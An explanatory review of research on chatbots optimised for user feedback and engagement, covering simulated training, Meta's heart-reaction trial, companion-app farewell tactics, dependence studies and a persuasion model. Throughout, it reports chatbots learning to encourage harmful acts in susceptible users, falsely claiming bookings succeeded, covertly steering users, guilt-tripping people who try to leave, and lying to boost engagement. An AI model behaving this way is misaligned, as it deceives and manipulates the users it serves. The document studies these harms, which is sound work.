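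The team also tried conversations of up to ten steps because, in theory, manipulation should get worse with a longer horizon. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. The team attributes this to a weak training method. That may be right, but the experiments still provide little evidence about long horizons. In therapy talk and political questions, the harmful behaviour arose without any later reward, since each conversation had only one rated reply.

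### Picking out the susceptible users

Most people would not reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so the team repeated the therapy setting with a susceptible minority of users who reward harmful encouragement and a majority who reward good advice. The team gave the chatbot a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot with memory might keep. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

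A small calculation with invented ratings shows when this pays. Suppose a susceptible user gives encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 5, while other users give encouragement a 2 and honest advice an 8. If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, encouragement earns more on average when:

4p > 6(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 0.6. If half of all users are susceptible, a clue raises p above 0.6 when it is slightly more than 1.5 times as common among them as among other users. If only 2% are susceptible, the clue has to be about 74 times as common.

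The profiles gave the chatbot very strong clues by describing susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on it. The team then made the clues less obvious. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

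Half the users in these follow-up tests were susceptible, so the tests don't show that a chatbot could find a susceptible 2% from faint clues. But a chatbot trained on its users' reactions can target individuals more easily than one trained on paid raters. The chatbot trained on paid raters usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

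### How the fixes fared

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely decreased.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline examples to give harmful replies. In booking help, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users might never notice this steering,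 whereas they would eventually discover a missing ticket.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. On two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference, and added safety training improved the scores even where it hadn't fixed the behaviour. A developer could detect more by examining the model's replies to the kinds of users it was trained on, but outsiders don't have those conversations.

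The team also asked one model to write out its reasoning before replying. In its reasoning about a man tempted to relapse into methamphetamine use, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to "keep him coming back to therapy". Yet its reward came from a single rating and included no return visits. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A chatbot's talk of keeping users is therefore poor evidence that its developer rewarded it for keeping them.

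### Hearts from real users

Unlike these simulations, Meta's experiment with heart reactions involved real people. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which differed only in how heavily a reward model that predicts hearts was weighted in training. Meta then randomly assigned users of its chatbot to one of the three, and each version received at least a million prompts.

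| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The versions were otherwise trained alike, so the differences can be attributed to the reward. The smaller gain in hearts is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores also fell.

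The chatbot also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they were correlated with retention, so this result shows that a company's ultimate goal can be a poor guide to how its model will behave.

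### Guilt at goodbye

Companion apps often try to keep users from leaving a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and they recorded the app's reply. They repeated this 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or role-played physical restraint. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used such pressure.

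De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six messages, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Further messages from the user | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
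| It exists only for the user and needs her | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that she is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| It grabs her arm and forbids her to go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger contributed to the extra messages in all five pressure conditions. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. About three quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

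A reward for longer conversations would favour all five of these tactics, but a reward for retention might not, because in a further experiment they also made people more inclined to stop using the app. Needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. A company that rewarded its chatbot for visits over several months might therefore end up with fewer pleas and more cliffhangers, which kept people in the conversation longest and annoyed few of them.

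It is unclear whether these apps plead because their developers trained them on engagement. In 2023 Chai published its method for rewarding replies that keep a conversation going, yet its chatbots pleaded least among the five. But Chai may have changed its methods since then, and nobody outside the other companies knows theirs. The researchers also picked popular characters on several of the apps, and a character described as possessive may beg a user to stay even without engagement training.

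### A benchmark for engagement hooks

General-purpose chatbots can also give people reasons to keep talking. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for engagement hooks, meaning any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers and invitations to come back. If the user with the difficult manager asks for one email and the chatbot also offers to be there whenever work gets hard, that offer could be a hook, even if she finds it kind.

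Hooks are one of nine behaviours in the benchmark, alongside flattery, claims to have feelings and offers to replace human company. The benchmark contains 969 opening messages, about a third taken directly from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest rewritten from real ones. Each message is used to test for the behaviours it drew from at least one of several older models, which gives 3,147 checks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judges the replies.

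Across 26 models, the failure rate has fallen sharply at some companies. xAI's Grok 3 failed 67.3% of the checks, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60%. The questions were already public, which might explain why the newest models did well, but Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also came first and second on longer conversations that the researchers had kept private.

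These rates cover all nine behaviours, so a low rate doesn't guarantee few hooks, although hooks are not among the three most common failures. The rates also overstate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the researchers selected messages that had already provoked them. Still, the improvement is evidence against the idea that competition for users must make each new chatbot clingier than the last. Huang and colleagues say they measure precursors of harm, and that measuring harm itself would require following users over time.

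### Romance and the length of a conversation

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, shared by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, or by their families. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They used a language model to label each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and its labels agreed moderately well with their own.

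After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Rewarding a chatbot for long conversations would therefore seem to encourage it to express romantic interest and claim sentience.

But Moore and colleagues write that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. Their method compares messages at the same relative position in a conversation. Halfway through a conversation of 20 messages, 10 remain, while halfway through one of 200, 100 remain. If romance usually takes a long time to develop, most romantic messages will come from long conversations, so more messages will follow them even if they don't keep users talking.

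The study included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion, so it can't compare them with people who flirted with a chatbot briefly and came to no harm. It also measures the length of a conversation, not whether the person came back the next day.

### What would show that training was the cause

The farewell experiment established that the behaviour it tested keeps people talking, though only for a few minutes of chat. This doesn't show that a chatbot behaves this way because its developer rewarded it for keeping people talking. The behaviour could have come from elsewhere, for example from stories and forum posts in the model's original training data, or from a user's request for role-play.

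Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested several possible sources of inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim that the chatbot should have corrected or qualified. In three collections of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. The researchers also trained a small Llama model using an AI judge. Inappropriate agreement was a modest 2.95 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

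The largest effect, a 6.97-point rise in inappropriate agreement across 14 models, came from placing a description of the user just before her question and required no training. So if a study of long-term users finds that a chatbot flatters a woman more in June than it did in March, the cause may be that it now remembers more about her, even if no reward ever depended on her return.

Meta's experiment with hearts shows how to separate these causes. A developer would start from one model and train four copies, identical except for the reward from users:

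- The first gets no reward from users.
- The second gets a reward for immediate reactions.
- The third gets a reward when a user returns within 30 days.
- The fourth gets the same 30-day rewards, shuffled at random among the conversations.

The shuffled copy serves as a control, because further training can weaken a model's safety training regardless of what it rewards. The developer would then give all four copies the same farewells, requests and user profiles, and count the pleas, cliffhangers and declarations of love in their replies. If the third copy produced more of these than the fourth, the link between replies and return visits would be the cause. A trial with real users could then compare the third copy with a version that has these phrases filtered out, to test whether the phrases bring people back or merely accompany something else that does.

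A negative result might only mean that the training failed. The ten-step simulations found no extra harm, possibly because the training method couldn't learn over that many steps, and returns after 30 days are a far noisier signal. If the trained model still said goodbye politely, the developer would have to check that training had raised return visits at all before treating this behavior as reassuring.

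## Measuring dependence and preference change in chatbot users

A chatbot's replies can show what it has learned to do, but not whether a user has become dependent on it. To find that out, researchers have to study the user. They can measure several things, and each measure has a blind spot:

| What researchers measure | How | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported dependence | Questionnaires about emotional need, compulsive use and similar experiences | Dependence that users haven't noticed or won't admit |
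| Use | Logs of messages, minutes and visits, sometimes with automated labels for emotional content | Why people use the chatbot, and everything they do elsewhere |
| Reactions to losing access | Distress during an outage, after a change of model or in an enforced break | Whether the user misses a habit or a useful tool |
| Displacement | Time with other people, or performance on a task without the chatbot | What the user's life would have been like without it |
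| Preferences | Ratings or choices, repeated over months | Whether the chatbot caused a change |

In June, the user with the difficult manager might be unable to write a hard email alone, yet score low on a questionnaire about emotional dependence because she has no feelings for the chatbot. Her log would show daily visits for ninety days whether or not she could write the email herself. Asking her to write one without help would be more informative, but only if she had taken the same test in March.

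*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. Some users described grief or distress over a companion app even though they knew it was artificial, and service interruptions could feel like the loss of a relationship. The posts show that these reactions occur, but they can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress.

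### Emotional use in ChatGPT's records

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT users in two linked projects. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, a language model checked them for 25 signs of emotional use, such as pet names or requests for support, and no person read them. The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and followed about 6,000 of its heaviest users for three months.

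Even among these heavy users, most people showed the majority of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In a separate survey with 4,076 responses, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did also showed more signs of affection in their conversations, which suggests that the automated labels at least partly reflect how users feel.

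Over the three months, emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but it rose steadily in a small number of people. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the rise. The declines are also hard to interpret. People entered the study group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode, so some of them were probably at a peak in their use.

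In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

OpenAI warns that detecting a condition this rare means accepting some false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of users are really attached in this way. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag 0.15% of all users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. The company also expects its estimates to change as its definitions and methods improve, so a different figure next year might not mean users had changed.

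The estimate covers only one kind of dependence. OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so it would probably not count someone who has lost the ability to write her own emails.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

The second project was a randomized trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each of which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

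The trial measured four outcomes with standard questionnaires: loneliness (ULS-8), contact with other people (LSNS-6), emotional dependence (ADS-9) and problematic use (PCUS). Fang and colleagues detected no effect of the assigned conditions on any of them. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned.

Phang and colleagues summarize the same trial more favourably for voice, reporting that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. But this adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose the engaging voice has no effect on loneliness but doubles everyone's usage time. Lonely people use text for 10 minutes a day or voice for 20, and everyone else uses text for 5 minutes or voice for 10. Among people who use the chatbot for 10 minutes a day, all the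 text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice seems to reduce loneliness. Comparing everyone in each group, regardless of usage time, avoids this mistake.

The trial had other weaknesses as a test of dependence. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the baseline already included any immediate effect. Participants ended the month less lonely on average but also socializing less. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

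### Varying how much the chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot's behaviour more precisely by using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the internal activity of a Llama model as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more personal and more inclined to talk about itself, and subtracting it made the model cooler and more formal. They created five versions of the model and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of them. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

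The table gives the difference between the relationship-seeking versions and the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was in the first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, over the month | +0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations ended, over the month | +6.0 |
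| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The warm versions lost most of their advantage in liking, while participants became sadder at the end of conversations, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less understood as the month went on. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of the warm versions on emotional or social health.

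A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate how engaging people find a warm chatbot after a month. Waiting a month to measure the reward would not necessarily lead to a better choice, because the warm chatbot's advantage in ratings would shrink, but it would still score clearly higher on how much people wanted more AI companionship. The trial can't show how these feelings would affect return visits, because participants had scheduled sessions.

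Kirk and colleagues also looked for a behavioural sign of attachment. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate trial of 1,506 people who had talked to a model only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Participants said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions. Many also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly on average.

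For 23% of participants, wanting increased while liking fell, which the team calls a signal of dependency formation. This label describes the direction of the two trends but gives little indication of their severity, so the 23% and OpenAI's 0.15% are not rival estimates of the same problem. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. About one more person fitted the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

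### Advice that people follow

A single conversation with a chatbot can influence what someone does afterwards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People were slightly more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had access to their personal details.

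Personal advice from a chatbot produced no detectable gain in well-being over talking to one about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 on the study's combined scale (plausible range −0.07 to 0.04). Since both groups used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already prepared to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A company might therefore credit its advice with an improvement that had another cause.

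The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice. Sycophantic advice can do harm. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), it reduced people's intentions to help or make up with others.

### Lonely people and heavy users

Heavy users may be lonelier than other people even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. In a group of 1,000 people, 500 might be lonely. If 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users, 150 of the 200 heavy users (75%) will be lonely, compared with 350 of the other 800 people (44%). A survey would find a strong link between heavy use and loneliness that comes entirely from who chose to use the chatbot heavily.

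Following the same people over time lets researchers see which change came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and companions, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and they also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves.

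After accounting for people's initial well-being, Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between early chatbot use and well-being a year later. The link they found was indirect, through chatbot use at the follow-up. People who used chatbots intensively at that point spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the same survey measured current use, time with others and well-being, so the effect could run the other way. For example, someone who became depressed that winter might have stayed at home and turned to a chatbot.

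The estimated path from chatbot use to well-being through time with others is also weak. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in time with others. A change of one standard deviation in time with others was associated with a change of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use.

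Whether chatbot use appears to make people lonelier can depend on how loneliness is measured. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. When the measure was a single question about emotional isolation, increases in chatbot use predicted later isolation, and isolation predicted later use. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

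Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or do something else removes the problem of self-selection. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared companion chatbot users with a control group in a 21-day trial of 183 people and found no overall effect on users' social lives. 404 Media describes another trial, in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 300 new university students to message a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write one sentence a day. After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

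Purpose-built apps may do slightly better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, the well-being app that didn't pressure users to stay when they said goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' tests. Students given the app showed improvements in loneliness and belonging, with standardized effects of 0.03 and 0.04. Though small, these improvements are a reason not to treat all regular chatbot use as harmful.

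These trials measure the average effect of fairly light use over weeks, and researchers could hardly assign people to spend hours a day with a companion chatbot. But a company could randomly offer some users a higher message limit and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If the offer added ten minutes of use a day on average and raised loneliness by 0.1 points, each extra daily minute would account for 0.01 points. This calculation works only if the offer affects loneliness through extra use alone, and it applies only to people whose use the offer changes.

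### Payments, breaks and self-imposed limits

Even a perfect measure of how chatbots affect loneliness would not show why people keep using them. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied this question for social media. They paid some people to use it less for a limited time and let some set limits on their own future use. People kept using social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. People also used the limits to cut their use substantially, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted to.

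The same approach could separate habit from usefulness among chatbot users. Consider two invented users who each open a chatbot five times a week. The first has five useful tasks a week and no habit. The second has only two, but each week's use also creates a pull equal to 60% of that use in the next week:

visits this week = 2 + 0.6 × visits last week

At five visits a week, this comes to 2 + 3 = 5, so her use stays steady and her log looks the same as the first user's. A company then pays both users to stay away for three weeks. When the payments stop, their logs differ:

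| Week after the break | User with no habit | User with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.4 |

The temporary drop shows that three of the second user's five weekly visits depended on her earlier use. Real use varies from week to week, so researchers would compare large groups and assign the payments at random. They would also have to check what people did during the break, because someone who learned to write her own emails or switched to a rival chatbot might visit less afterwards for that reason.

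Habitual visits may have helped users even if use drops after the break. Offering users a limit helps show what they want for themselves. Someone who is happy with her use has little reason to restrict it, while someone who keeps opening the app against her own plans may welcome a limit she can't easily override. But a user with a problem may still refuse a limit, because she hasn't noticed the problem or fears needing the chatbot in an emergency.

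Researchers can use enforced breaks, including accidental ones such as outages, to see how people manage without the chatbot. Distress on the first day is weak evidence of dependence, since anyone may be upset when a useful tool stops working. Distress from a broken habit should fade over the following weeks, but the difficulty of doing a task without a useful tool should last as long as the task does.

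To find out whether users have lost an ability, researchers need to compare them with people who haven't had the chatbot. They could randomly give some people access in March and make others wait until June, then ask everyone to write an email without help before the second group gets access. If the first group wrote worse emails, the chatbot would have left them less able to write emails than they would have been without it. Taking the chatbot away from current users can't establish this, because they may have struggled with emails before they started using it.

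### Attachment, addiction or neither

A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concludes that researchers have not established that people form true attachments to chatbots or that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. If that is right, questionnaires adapted from research on addiction or relationships may be measuring something else. A high score might reflect frequent use, enthusiasm, or loneliness that began long before the person started using a chatbot.

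According to Harvard's D3 Institute, De Freitas points to four signs of attachment: people stay close to someone, feel distress at separation, seek comfort from them under stress, and draw enough security from them to face the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, citing work that includes a study of 14 Replika users. A study this small can show that some people describe their companion this way, but it is weak evidence for claims about chatbot users in general.

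The trials so far give the sceptics a fair case. Addiction usually involves loss of control and continued use despite harm, and the chatbots caused no detectable average harm in either the four-week ChatGPT trial or Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues think displacement, in which heavy use crowds out healthier activities, may describe their results better than severe dependency. But the trials were short and studied general populations, so they could easily have missed serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

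The dispute over whether dependence on a chatbot is an addiction matters for diagnosis and treatment. It matters less for choosing the chatbot's reward, because reliance can displace a user's friendships or skills even if no psychiatrist would call her addicted.

### Changes in what people want

Researchers have measured preference change in chatbot users far less than loneliness or dependence. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial. People who talked to a warm chatbot for a month wanted AI companionship more than those who talked to a cold one, after the researchers adjusted for how much they wanted it at the start. A single conversation made no detectable difference a month later. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference can't be due to the kind of person who chooses a warm chatbot. The trial measured what people said they would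 seek, not what they later chose, and it ended too soon to show whether the change lasted.

Researchers studying whether chatbots change preferences also need to know how much preferences change anyway. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks for *HorizonBench*, a test of whether AI models keep up with users' changing preferences. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, risk and work style, on a seven-point scale. They also named an experience planned for the next two weeks and six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after the experience.

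In 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This percentage includes changes that would have happened without the event and apparent changes caused by people rating themselves inconsistently. The survey did not test whether chatbots cause such changes.

Suppose researchers randomly assigned people to two chatbots and counted large shifts in preferences in the same way, with at most one per person. If 17.5% of people using the first chatbot showed such a shift, about 27% of those using the second would have to show one for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance with 160 people in each group. With 2,000 in each group, 20% would be enough. Detecting small effects on preferences would therefore require large trials, even though such effects could matter a great deal across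 millions of users.

Participants also predicted their own future ratings, which would be useful in a chatbot study. Researchers could ask a user in March what she expects to want in June, and add a question about what she hopes to want. Her answers would help them distinguish a change she had hoped for, such as more confidence at work, from one she had hoped to avoid, such as a growing need for reassurance.

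Inferring preferences from conversations, as companies might prefer to do, is unreliable. In the main part of *HorizonBench*, 25 AI models read six months of simulated conversations and chose which of five replies best suited the user's current preferences. The best model was right 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the reply that suited the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. Li and colleagues kept only difficult questions, so the score would probably be higher in ordinary use. But a company that relied on such inferences could still miss changes in its users' preferences.

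Choices can supplement what people say about themselves if everyone has the same options, as in the post-period of Google's ads experiments. Once a month, a company could show users in every group the same two replies to the same problem, one soothing and one blunt, and ask which they would rather have received. If users of a soothing chatbot increasingly chose the soothing reply while other users did not, that would suggest their taste had changed.

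Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for datasets that follow users over long periods and for measures of how their behaviour changes. They give the example of a user whose mentions of depressive thoughts may look unremarkable in one conversation but reveal a worsening trend over several. They also suggest that language models could estimate people's scores on psychological scales from what they write, which would avoid repeated questionnaires, though they warn that these estimates are only weak approximations.

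Mitchell and colleagues want these measurements to guide how developers train models, which again raises the problem of long-term rewards. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for lowering a user's estimated dependence, the chatbot could earn the reward by helping her manage alone or by steering her away from the words the estimate relies on. To tell which had happened, the developer would need another measure that is not used in training, such as an occasional questionnaire or an email the user writes without the chatbot.

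## What a short horizon removes and what it leaves

A developer worried about rewarding dependence could stop counting what users do later and reward each response only for its immediate rating. Researchers disagree about how much this would help. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike favoured keeping systems myopic so that they gain nothing from changing people. Others have found examples in which a system with a one-step horizon still gains by influencing someone. Minmin Chen, who worked on YouTube's Reinforce system, suggested that a longer horizon could remove some bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that all of them are partly right, because changing the horizon has three separate effects.

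### Three effects of the horizon

The horizon limits what a system can learn to do. If changing a user takes twenty steps, a system trained on episodes of ten steps never completes the change, so training can't reinforce it. A chatbot whose episodes end after one reply can't learn to run a three-week routine that makes someone doubt her own emails, or a three-week writing course.

The horizon also determines whether influencing the user gains more reward than it loses. In the earlier example of a chatbot that hooks its user, a five-week horizon is long enough to hook her, but the chatbot still earns more by serving her well.

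The last effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon hides later harm. If an answer pleases a user today but loses her trust in the chatbot next month, a reward measured only through today reflects just her pleasure.

### Clickbait at short and long horizons

To illustrate hidden costs, Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user either news or clickbait. A user who trusts the recommender reacts better to clickbait at first, but it leaves her disillusioned, and she then gets less out of later recommendations. Suppose she gives these scores, which are invented, and one piece of clickbait disillusions her for good:

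| User | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned | 2 | 1 |

Over ten days, three policies earn the following:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Whatever scores best today (clickbait once, then news) | 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 |
| News every day | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| News for nine days, then clickbait | 9 × 5 + 8 = 53 |

The myopic policy misleads her on the first day and loses her trust. The best ten-day policy also misleads her, but only on the last day, when there is no later reward to lose. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version.

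A horizon that moves forward each day avoids this last-day problem. With these scores, a two-day horizon is enough. News today and clickbait tomorrow would earn 13, while clickbait today and news tomorrow would earn 10, so the recommender shows news today. Tomorrow it plans for two days again and chooses news again.

A chatbot's equivalent of clickbait might be telling a user that her angry email to her manager is perfect. She may be happy with that answer until her manager replies. A reward based on today's rating favours the false praise, but one that includes next week's ratings may not, provided she connects the manager's reply with the chatbot's advice.

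In these two invented examples, any moving horizon between two days and five weeks would discourage both the clickbait and the hook. An intermediate horizon doesn't always work, though. Carroll and colleagues show that some kinds of influence can increase reward at short and long horizons but not in between, while others do so only in between. To choose a horizon, a developer would have to know which kinds of influence its product makes possible.

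### A lie that pays within one step

The user in the clickbait case never suspects that the recommender might mislead her. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) shows that an emotional support chatbot can gain from lying even to a user who knows how often it lies and reasons perfectly about it. The paper adapts Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's standard economic model of persuasion.

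A user is in a bad emotional state with probability p and would then benefit from talking to the chatbot. Otherwise she is in a good state and would do better to stay away. The chatbot knows her state, but she doesn't. The chatbot's payoff is 1 whenever she engages. Her payoff is 1 − x if she engages in a bad state, x if she stays away in a good one, and 0 otherwise, so she engages only if she thinks the probability of a bad state is at least x. Since p is less than x, she stays away if the chatbot tells her nothing.

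The developer decides in advance how often the chatbot will report a bad state, and the user knows these rates. The chatbot has no reason to hide a bad state, so it always reports one truthfully. Let q be the probability that it reports a bad state when she is actually in a good one. After hearing that she is in a bad state, she works out the probability that this is true:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

She engages if this is at least x. The chatbot can therefore raise q until the two are equal, which gives:

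q = p(1 − x) / ((1 − p)x)

The probability that she engages is then:

p + (1 − p)q = p + p(1 − x)/x = p/x

Suppose p is 0.2 and x is 0.5, so q is 0.25. Of 100 users, 20 are in a bad state, and the chatbot tells all of them that they are. It also tells 20 of the 80 users in a good state that they are in a bad one. All 40 engage, because a report of a bad state is right half the time, which just meets their threshold.

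These results match the formulas in the paper, but one of its comparisons needs correcting. Pahuja and colleagues say engagement is zero without persuasion, whether the chatbot says nothing or always tells the truth. That is right for a silent chatbot, but a truthful one would attract the 20 users who need support, so lying raises engagement from p to p/x, or from 20% to 40%.

The correction also changes what the lies cost the user:

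| Chatbot's policy | Users who engage | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0% | 0.4 |
| Always tells the truth | 20% | 0.5 |
| Lies to a quarter of users in a good state | 40% | 0.4 |

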